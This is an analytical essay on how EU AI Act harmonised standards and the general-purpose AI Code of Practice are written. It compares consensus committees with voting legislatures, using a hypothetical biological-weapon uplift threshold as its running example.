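The Commission has already used its judgement in a dispute about the meaning of "risk". JTC 21 could have saved time by reusing ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on how organisations manage AI. The Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable for the AI Act's article on quality management, partly because the two texts defined risk in fundamentally different ways. ISO management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. International experts had agreed on the ISO definition, but that did not help companies comply with the Act. For example, a hiring tool that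 unfairly rejects older applicants might pose little risk to its maker's objectives but a serious risk to the applicants.

### What the experts can do with a disputed threshold

Suppose the Commission asks for a standard for when a model "significantly helps" a novice build a biological weapon. Half of the working group wants to set the threshold at a 25 percent increase in novices' success, and the other half wants 100 percent.

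The experts could compromise on 50 percent. Every company would then face the same number, but it would reflect the experts' bargaining positions more than evidence about danger. It might also be hard to apply. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was too small to distinguish a 50 percent increase from no increase.

The committee could instead prescribe a process. The standard might require a trial of a minimum size, a panel that includes a virologist and a security specialist, and a written explanation of why the panel considered the measured uplift acceptable. Both sides of the committee could support this, just as legislators who disagree can vote for the same vague word. But two companies with identical results might still reach opposite conclusions.

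Pouget and colleagues expect the standards on high-risk AI to take this form. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system until it is "judged to be acceptable", without specifying who must find it acceptable. A standard could specify this and list the hazards to consider, the methods for estimating them and the occasions for consulting the public. In food safety, experts have decades of experience with the same products, so they can set a maximum lead content in parts per million, and a laboratory can test a sample against it. AI systems are too varied and too new for that, so Pouget and colleagues think people applying the standards will still need expert judgement.

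This may conflict with what the Commission wants. Under the checklist it plans to use for its final review, a standard should leave no room for "arbitrary choices", its tests should be reproducible, and companies should be able to demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of its maker. A panel's verdict on "acceptable" risk does not fit these criteria well. The experts could meet the reproducibility criterion by specifying exact steps, such as the size of the trial and the panel's voting rule, but the panel's conclusion would still be a judgement.

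A third possibility is to leave the threshold out. According to Pouget and colleagues, working groups sometimes drop very controversial material, and the finished standard may then cover less than the Commission requested. In the example, the standard would explain how to run the trial but not what result counts as significant. A company that followed it would be safe from challenge over its methods, but it would get no presumption of conformity on the disputed question and would have to interpret "significantly" for itself.

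If the experts cannot agree even on that, they may produce no standard. If comments at the enquiry stage are very negative, the committee may have to rewrite the draft completely and hold a second enquiry. A company waiting for guidance may find this delay much the same as having no standard.

### Holtman's argument about failure to agree

Koen Holtman, who co-wrote the guide and participates in JTC 21, thinks that people outside the process worry too much about disagreement among experts. He argues that a safety standard defines a level of safety and the ways to verify that a system has reached it. If the experts accept no method of verification for some kind of system, that kind of system has no way to comply with the standard, though the text usually leaves this implicit. If the law makes compliance a condition of sale, the system's maker cannot legally sell it in the EU or let people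 there use it over the internet.

On this view, disagreement leads to caution, and the developer bears the burden of uncertainty. Holtman adds that the most unpredictable technologies are the easiest cases, because experts quickly agree that nobody knows how to verify their safety. OpenAI, by contrast, read its Preparedness Framework to mean that it did not have to add safeguards, because there was no good test for autonomy.

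The argument holds only if companies must comply with the standard, and the AI Act does not require them to. Holtman concedes that the Act provides other legal routes, though he denies that they allow a company to escape all expert scrutiny. A provider can ignore the standards and work out for itself what the Act requires, but it then loses the presumption of conformity and must be ready to defend its interpretation.

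The scrutiny a company then faces depends on its product. Under Article 43, a company that sells a high-risk biometric system, such as one that identifies faces in a crowd, must have an independent body assess the system if the company has not fully applied harmonised standards. Holtman's claim is right for that company, but the maker of a hiring tool assesses its own product whether or not a standard exists, and an outside expert may never examine it unless an authority later asks for the documents.

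The European Commission can also write "common specifications" under Article 41 if the standards are late or inadequate, and following these brings a presumption of conformity too. If it did so because the committee could not agree, the Commission would make the decision instead. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

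The EU's response to late standards is harder to reconcile with Holtman's argument. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems rather than keeping those systems off the market until the experts had agreed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Omnibus did this to allow time for the standards. Companies can meanwhile sell systems that comply with neither a standard nor the postponed rules.

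Holtman could fairly reply that he was describing a finished standard that gave one dangerous system no way to comply, whereas in this case almost every standard was late and the delay affected many harmless products. Legislators would probably be less willing to postpone a law for one product that experts considered unsafe. But if that product were the most capable AI model on the market, its developer and many of its customers would press for the same postponement. Disagreement among experts leads to caution only if legislators have made safety a condition of sale and keep that condition in force despite the disagreement.

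### The record of JTC 21

JTC 21 first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. In August 2024 the committee's chair said they would take until the end of 2025. Missing the deadline had no automatic consequences. According to media reports in May 2025, an internal timeline scheduled most of the standards for after August 2026, when the rules on high-risk systems were then due to apply. This batch would reportedly cover only some of the legal requirements.

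The committee relies on experts whom CEN and CENELEC do not pay for their time. The requirements it had to meet also changed while it worked, because the Act was not final until 2024 and the Commission amended its request in 2025. Some of the delay came from disputes over wording. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported in November 2025 that the group on risk management had only just finished dealing with requests to reconsider its definitions and its requirements for a risk management system, and still had to deal with requests about the risk management process itself.

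On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, postponed any new project not directly linked to the Commission's request until JTC 21 had dealt with the comments from the enquiries. An expert who wanted JTC 21 to start work on dangerous capabilities would have had to wait.

At a meeting on 14–16 October, the boards took further steps to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote after a positive enquiry.

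The small group weakens the consensus stage. Normally, a draft goes forward only when the working group agrees on it, so an expert who objects to a definition can hold up the draft until the leaders have tried to resolve the objection. An expert who receives a finished draft for final comments has less influence, especially when the organisers are trying to make up for lost time.

When experts reject a country's comments after the enquiry, they normally risk that country voting against the standard in the formal vote, so they have a reason to look for a compromise. Skipping the formal vote removes that reason and leaves national bodies with less influence. The boards also decided that comments from a positive enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard. A country that liked most of a draft but considered one definition dangerously loose would have to either vote against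 the whole text or accept the definition until the standard was revised.

CEN and CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary. They pointed out that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that every national member could still take part in the enquiry. That is a reasonable defence of the vote, which remains open and could still defeat a bad draft. It is less convincing as a defence of consensus, because a draft can pass without anyone having tried to resolve a large minority's objections.

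According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, the leaders of several standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus-building process. The ETUC newsletter also reports that experts in the working groups had concerns, and that the chair took these concerns into account when preparing a plan to carry out the decisions.

The first standard to complete the procedure was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. This was almost 18 months after the original deadline. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers of high-risk systems that follow EN 18286 will be presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act.

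The working group for EN 18286 agreed on its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began, without help from the new drafting group. Its agreement is therefore not evidence that the October measures were necessary. Agreement may have been easier because Article 17 concerns a company's internal procedures, such as who checks a system before release and how staff keep records, so the experts could write the standard without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The risk management group, which must address that question more directly, was still working on its draft. Two standards are too few to prove a pattern, but they fit the expectation that a committee can agree on a process sooner than on a threshold.

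In October 2026 the Commission proposed a general reform of European standardisation. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, involve more researchers and civil society groups, and make harmonised standards free to read. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal. More participants may improve a definition, but they also give the chair more interests to reconcile, which could make it harder to write standards faster.

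### Who takes part and who can watch

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September, as she explained to the Commission's president in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

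The European Commission replied that it had no official statistics on participation. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. This is some evidence against the complaint, but the combined figure doesn't show the size of each group. The Commission gave no response rate, and an "independent" expert might be a consultant with industry clients. A head count also doesn't measure influence, since an engineer whose employer pays her to attend every meeting can shape a text more than three academics who come when their teaching allows.

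Groups outside industry hold some important positions. ETUC leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the group that wrote EN 18286. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly follows the work. The EU gives these four organisations a combined €4.2 million or so a year, but that money has to cover their work on standards of every kind, from toys to batteries.

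The Commission also defended industry's central role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical skill and industry experience, and that companies are the main users of the standards and need legal certainty. The first argument is a good reason to involve engineers in designing a test, but it is much weaker for defining a term such as "acceptable" risk, which, like "significant" uplift, is partly a question of policy. The second doesn't account for people such as job applicants, who don't use the standards but are affected by them.

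Outsiders cannot easily check either side's account. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation, and working drafts are confidential. Readers of a published standard may therefore know how it defines a term but not be able to find out who proposed or opposed the definition.

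The legal argument is about when a standard becomes part of the law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The Commission maintains that this applies only after citation, since a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission has a point, because the court's ruling concerned finished standards. But the experts have settled the wording by the time a standard is cited, so publication comes too late for anyone who wants to change a definition. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but without the minutes they may not know which terms the experts found difficult.

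In April 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the standards work. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked whether the Commission could legally demand more openness from the standards organisations. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), on 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of AI standards. An Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, but EU institutions often follow such requests.

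### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU has used a different procedure for the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act required the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with their duties. Signing doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. Most of the leading developers signed the Code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

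For the Code, the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, could comment. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and held separate workshops with model developers. They decided which comments to accept, without a consensus requirement or a vote by participants on the text. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives then judged it adequate.

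The Code took less than a year, compared with more than three years from the Commission's first request to the citation of EN 18286. Part of the difference is that a harmonised standard has to be more detailed and pass a legal review. Still, the Code's chairs could end an argument by choosing a wording, whereas the leaders of a standards committee first have to try to reconcile the two sides.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes the weapons risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, which is almost as vague as "significantly helps a novice". The chairs required each company to define its own "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four risks, instead of choosing a numerical threshold for dangerous capabilities.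 The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin.

The Code requires measurable tiers. A company could set a tier for biological weapons at a 50 percent increase in novices' success in a specified trial, but not at "meaningful uplift" with no test attached. This is stricter than California's requirement, which lets a company describe its thresholds in words. But another company could set its tier at a 500 percent increase, which is just as measurable and far more permissive. The AI Office's main textual objection would be that the Code requires "appropriate" tiers and this one isn't.

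The Code uses "appropriate" in many of its measures and defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether a company uses best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The AI Office can use this definition to argue against the 500 percent tier, since a tier that a model reaches only after it has become very dangerous does little to reduce the risk. The definition is less helpful for choosing between 50 and 100 percent. It also becomes more demanding as methods improve, so a test that was appropriate in 2025 might not be in 2027, even if nobody amends the Code.

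The European Commission has begun to explain some of this wording. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the Code's eighth commitment, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of each term, and general principles such as proportionality. A company must give the people responsible "appropriate resources", which include staff, money, information and computing power, and take "appropriate measures" to ensure that they approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way. The report sets out priorities for all of these duties but provides a detailed checklist only for dividing up the responsibilities.

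A checklist of this kind can settle whether a company has appointed somebody to oversee risk, but not whether a 500 percent tier is appropriate, which is covered by a different part of the Code. A company could also dispute the report's interpretation of the Code, because the report does not amend the Code itself.

A harmonised standard could eventually replace the companies' own tiers with common ones, but *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code before requesting one, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. If the Commission made its request in January 2027, the standard would arrive in 2033 if it took the current average of six years, or in 2031 if it took the proposed four. Waiting has an advantage, because experts who wrote a capability threshold now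 would have little experience to base it on. Until a standard exists, each company will draft its own tiers, and the AI Office will have to decide which are appropriate.

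## Comparing a consensus committee with a voting legislature

A legislature can choose between a 50 percent and a 500 percent tier by counting votes, while a standards committee has to look for a figure that no important group keeps opposing. The two procedures can give different results even when the same people take part with the same views.

### One dispute under three voting rules

Suppose five members must decide how much a model has to help novices before it counts as dangerous. They set the threshold as an uplift factor, where a factor of 2 means that novices succeed twice as often with the model as without it. A lower threshold is stricter because it covers more models. The members prefer 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10, and each likes a threshold less the further it is from their own figure.

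Under majority rule, three votes are enough, and the group settles on 2. The members at 2, 4 and 10 would vote against any lower figure, and the members at 1.2, 1.5 and 2 would vote against any higher one. Political scientists call this the median voter result, because the middle preference wins. The outcome is the median rather than the average, which would be 3.74, so the member at 10 could demand a factor of 100 without changing it.

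An election then replaces the member who preferred 1.5 with one who prefers 6. The preferences are now 1.2, 2, 4, 6 and 10, and the majority moves the threshold to 4. A model that triples novices' success counted as dangerous before the election but no longer does, although the four remaining members have not changed their minds and nobody has produced new evidence. If the new member had preferred 1.9, the threshold would have stayed at 2.

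Suppose instead that changing the threshold requires unanimity, and the original five members inherit a threshold of 3. The member who prefers 1.2 vetoes any increase, and the member who prefers 10 vetoes any reduction. Any starting threshold from 1.2 to 10 would stay in place for the same reason, even if, like 3, it is nobody's first choice. The election doesn't change this. Unanimity therefore protects a threshold from a new majority even when the threshold was badly chosen.

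Vague wording can end this deadlock, just as it can win over a divided legislature. If the three stricter members expect a regulator to read "significant" as 2, and the other two expect 4, all five prefer the word to a threshold of 3. They agree only because they don't know who will interpret the word or how. If they all knew that the regulator would choose 4, the stricter members would object to "significant" as firmly as to a threshold of 4.

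Many bodies use a rule between these two. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites an ISO rule that lets two-thirds of the participating members approve a draft, provided that the committee has tried to resolve the negative votes. In a group of five, that means four votes. The original members could then lower a threshold of 5, because four of them prefer a smaller figure, but they could not move any threshold between 1.5 and 4. After the election, the fixed range would run from 2 to 6, so a threshold of 2 would stay in place. The ranges are the same for a consensus committee whose leaders may overrule one objector but not two. Two chambers and an executive veto can similarly make a legislature's decisions hard to change.

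The example assumes that members disagree about only one thing, have fixed preferences and make no side deals. If they must also decide who counts as a novice, majority rule may have no stable result. One majority can prefer package A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes then has great influence. Preferences can also change when members see new evidence. Side deals are common in legislatures, where the member at 10 might accept 2 in return for support on a tax bill. They are rarer in standards bodies, partly because competing firms that paid one another to agree could violate antitrust law, as Farrell and Simcoe explain.

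### Waiting for the other side to give in

A committee member who can neither outvote rivals nor pay them to concede can win only by holding out longer. Farrell and Simcoe model a committee that must choose one of two proposals and cannot compromise between them. Each proposal has a sponsor, who alone knows how good it is. Both sponsors would rather have either proposal than no standard, but the winner gets a larger share of the benefit, perhaps because it owns a patent or already sells a product that fits the standard. Neither gains anything until one of them concedes.

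A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it waits longer. The sponsor of the worse proposal therefore gives in first, and the committee adopts the better one. The drawback is the delay. If W and L are the winner's and loser's shares, vested interest can be measured as v = (W − L)/L. Suppose that quality, q, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The general formula for how long a sponsor holds out then becomes:

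t = −(v / r) × ln(1 − q²)

Here r is the annual discount rate, or how much less a benefit is worth if it arrives a year later. At a rate of 10 percent, with two proposals of quality 0.5 and 0.8, the better proposal wins in both of the following cases, but the time it takes differs. The weaker sponsor concedes after 1.4 years if the winner gets 60 percent of the benefit (v = 0.5), and after 5.8 years if the winner gets 75 percent (v = 2).

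A neutral member who knows nothing about the quality of either proposal can sometimes improve on this by waiting a while before tossing a coin. The wait removes the poorest proposals, because their sponsors give in early, but after a certain point the loss from further delay outweighs the gain in quality. In the 75 percent case, that point comes after about ten months. A coin toss then gives an average quality of 0.65, worth about 0.60 when discounted to the start of the dispute. Waiting 5.8 years for a quality of 0.8 is worth only about 0.45.

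Meeting more often would not help these sponsors much, because they are waiting for each other to concede. Farrell and Simcoe quote a 1994 report by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which had cut the time for approving and publishing standards by 60 percent, although drafting took about as long as before. Committees can also end a dispute by putting both proposals in the text, as one did with two rival protocols in a standard for modems. That would not work for a safety threshold, because a standard that let developers choose between factors of 2 and 10 would in practice have a threshold of 10.

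### Evidence from internet standards

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested whether vested interests slow down real committees. He used the archives of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its working groups need only "rough consensus", and each group's chair decides when the group has reached it. Simcoe collected 2,601 proposals submitted to these groups between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Over roughly that period, the internet became a commercial network, and the private sector's share of participation rose by about 30 percentage points.

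Commercial proposals might take longer simply because they are more complex, so Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards, such as reports of experiments. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working groups, but companies have little reason to fight over them. Standards took 774 days on average, and the unendorsed documents took 595.

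He then estimated the private sector's share in each group from the email addresses on its mailing list. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an unendorsed document, so a 30-point rise would add nearly eight months. Other ways of comparing the two kinds of document gave estimates of 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. The highest and least precise estimate comes from a method that accounts for authors moving contested proposals out of the standards process.

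This is fairly good evidence that commercial conflict slowed the IETF down. It does not show that the extra months were wasted, and Simcoe points out that a slower process may produce a better standard or give users time to adapt. He also found that standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer in his main estimate. He attributes this to these authors having less to offer in a negotiation, since they usually cannot trade patent licences or support in other committees. Civil society groups that join a committee on AI thresholds could have the same difficulty.

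### What carries over to a safety threshold

AI developers also have a stake in where a threshold is set. A company whose model triples novices' success would much prefer a threshold of a factor of 4 to one of a factor of 2. Disputes will probably last longer as more money depends on the answer.

The more reassuring result, that the better proposal wins, is less likely to carry over because it depends on both sides wanting a standard. Two modems with different protocols cannot communicate, so both manufacturers lose sales while they argue. A developer that has no duties until the committee agrees may lose nothing by waiting, in which case its patience is weak evidence of its proposal's merits. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge a milder form of this problem, in which small firms may give in sooner because they are often keener than large ones to have a standard.

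A legislature could pressure the developer by enacting a strict default, such as a factor of 1.2, that applies until the committee agrees on something else. But then the strictest member would have no reason to agree to a change. Under unanimity, any default between 1.2 and 10 is the final result, so the legislature would in effect have chosen the threshold.

Members may also disagree about facts, such as whether a particular model doubles novices' success. If they all want the same thing, they have no reason to hold out and can settle the matter by sharing what they know, which a committee of experts is well suited to do. When the evidence is too thin to convince everybody, the voting rule matters again. If each of the five members has an independent 70 percent chance of judging the question correctly, a majority will be right 84 percent of the time. The five will be unanimous only about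 17 percent of the time, but when they are, they will almost always be right. Majority voting is therefore better if the group must decide now, and unanimity is better if a wrong answer would be much worse than none.

Both advantages shrink if all five members rely on the same developer's tests, because the members will tend to make the same mistakes. Facts and interests are also hard to separate. When a company's expert argues that a trial exaggerates uplift, the other members can't easily tell whether she has found a flaw or is protecting a product.

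### How the two bodies compare

| | Consensus committee | Voting legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Experts whom national bodies appoint, often with an employer paying for their time | Elected members, with outsiders limited to lobbying and testimony |
| If there is no agreement | No standard, or one that leaves out the disputed point | The existing law continues, which may mean no rule |
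| Speed | Usually several years | Less than a year for SB 53, more than three for the EU AI Act |
| Reasons given | Replies to comments, mostly in confidential papers | Public debates and recorded votes, but no general duty to justify a figure |
| Appeal | To the standards body's own boards; in the EU, governments and Parliament can object to a standard's legal status | To the courts, on limited grounds, and to voters |
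| Reopening | Periodic review, but a change needs a new consensus | At any time, if a majority wants it |

In the table, neither body is clearly faster. Hennessy and Mügge note in *European standardization in flux* that legislators like standards partly because they are easier to update than laws. This is true of a test procedure that every expert considers outdated, but less true of a disputed uplift factor, which a new legislative majority can change in one vote and a committee may be unable to change at all.

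When either body fails to agree, the effect is similar, because somebody still has to apply the law. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when no standard exists, a company's own account of how it complied tends to become the working meaning of the rule, and courts may later refer to it. Companies on a standards committee therefore have an incentive to keep the standard vague. They can also lobby legislators for vague wording, but a legislator who agrees has to vote in public.

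### Whether value judgements belong in a standard

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for governing AI through private consensus standards. It argues that critics compare standards bodies with a perfect regulator that does not exist, and that these bodies, though not necessarily ideal, look better than real government regulation. According to the paper, they draw on people who know the technology, respond faster when it changes, and write rules that companies can use in many countries. Because adoption is voluntary, companies can try competing standards and abandon the bad ones, whereas a mistake in a law binds everyone. One of the paper's examples is the Clipper Chip, an American government standard that would have given the police access to encrypted communications but failed within a few years, partly because a researcher found serious flaws in it.

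The argument from competition works well for Wi-Fi, which Mueller and Yoo say beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks because it was faster and had a longer range. Customers notice a slow connection, but not that a model's biological-weapon threshold is too high, and the people harmed by the mistake may never have used the model. If developers could choose freely among safety standards, many would have reason to choose the least demanding. Mueller and Yoo recognise the dangers of such a race to the bottom and of industry dominating the committees, but think that careful design and government support can manage both.

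Critics object more to who makes the decision than to its quality. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, examined the AI Act while it was still a draft. EU product law is supposed to leave political decisions to elected institutions and only technical ones to standards bodies. The law on recreational boats, for example, sets a maximum noise level in decibels, and engineers work out how to meet it. The draft AI Act instead required an "appropriate level of accuracy", which left the standards body to decide how many mistakes were acceptable. An uplift factor is the same kind of limit as a maximum permissible exposure to a hazard, which Galvagna says is the European Parliament's job to set.

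She recommends more money for civil society groups that want to take part, but doubts that their presence alone would answer the legal and political questions. She also proposes that the European Commission write common specifications and that a public benchmarking institute take up questions the committee avoids. Her evidence comes from a few interviews, and she does not treat it as conclusive.

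Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, would divide standard-setting by subject. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their "twin track" proposal. Standards bodies would stay in charge when the main aim is to make products work together or to provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission would preside over a more open process when a standard affects many groups whose interests conflict with the provider's, or when the need to protect those groups is politically contested. A dangerous-capability threshold fits both tracks because it provides minimum protection for safety and is politically contested. Yeung and Shaw accept that the criteria need more work.

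Mueller and Yoo reply to this kind of criticism that people can write a standard without pretending that values are technical, and that a well-run committee can give them a structured place to negotiate what fairness or accountability should mean. A committee could do this, but that doesn't explain why its members should have authority over people outside it. Under a consensus rule, the result may also depend more on who can tolerate delay than on who has the better argument.

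A different reply is that political control could damage the standards system. Hennessy and Mügge report that the EU, by its own admission, has taken an unusually active part in working-group discussions on AI, especially about fundamental rights, and warn that such intervention may undermine the legitimacy of European standardisation. This danger partly results from giving the committee political questions. If legislators had already chosen the acceptable level of risk, officials would have less reason to influence the engineers.

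### Dividing up a capability definition

The drafters of a capability definition can ask, for each part, whether people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree about it. If they would, the legislature should decide that part, or an official it names and can hold to account. If better evidence would end the disagreement, a technical body should decide.

Technical questions also differ in how quickly their answers go out of date. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that traditional international bodies struggle with value-laden issues and fast technical change. They recommend that these bodies handle well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and work with newer, faster organisations on "leading-edge" ones. Their case study was about bias in language models, but keeping up with technical change is at least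 as difficult for tests of dangerous capabilities.

For a rule on models that help novices build biological weapons, the work could be divided as follows:

- The legislature chooses the uplift factor, the kind of novice it is worried about, the duty that follows, and who bears the risk when the evidence is uncertain.
- The standards committee specifies how to recruit participants, how large a trial must be, and how to record and report the results.
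- A public testing institute chooses the current tasks and the methods for getting a model's best performance, and updates them as models change.

The legislature has to decide who bears the risk of uncertainty, because otherwise a committee could make the threshold easier or harder to meet without changing the number. If the threshold is a factor of 2, a model crosses it more easily when only a trial's best estimate must be above 2 than when the whole confidence interval must be. That choice determines whether the public or the developer bears the risk when a small trial gives an imprecise result.

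The law also needs a deadline for the committee and a named official who will set an interim method if the committee misses it. Just Security suggests testing the finished rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against a standard the company did not choose. A factor of 2 with no agreed method of measurement would fail that test, and so would a detailed trial procedure that let each developer decide what counts as significant.
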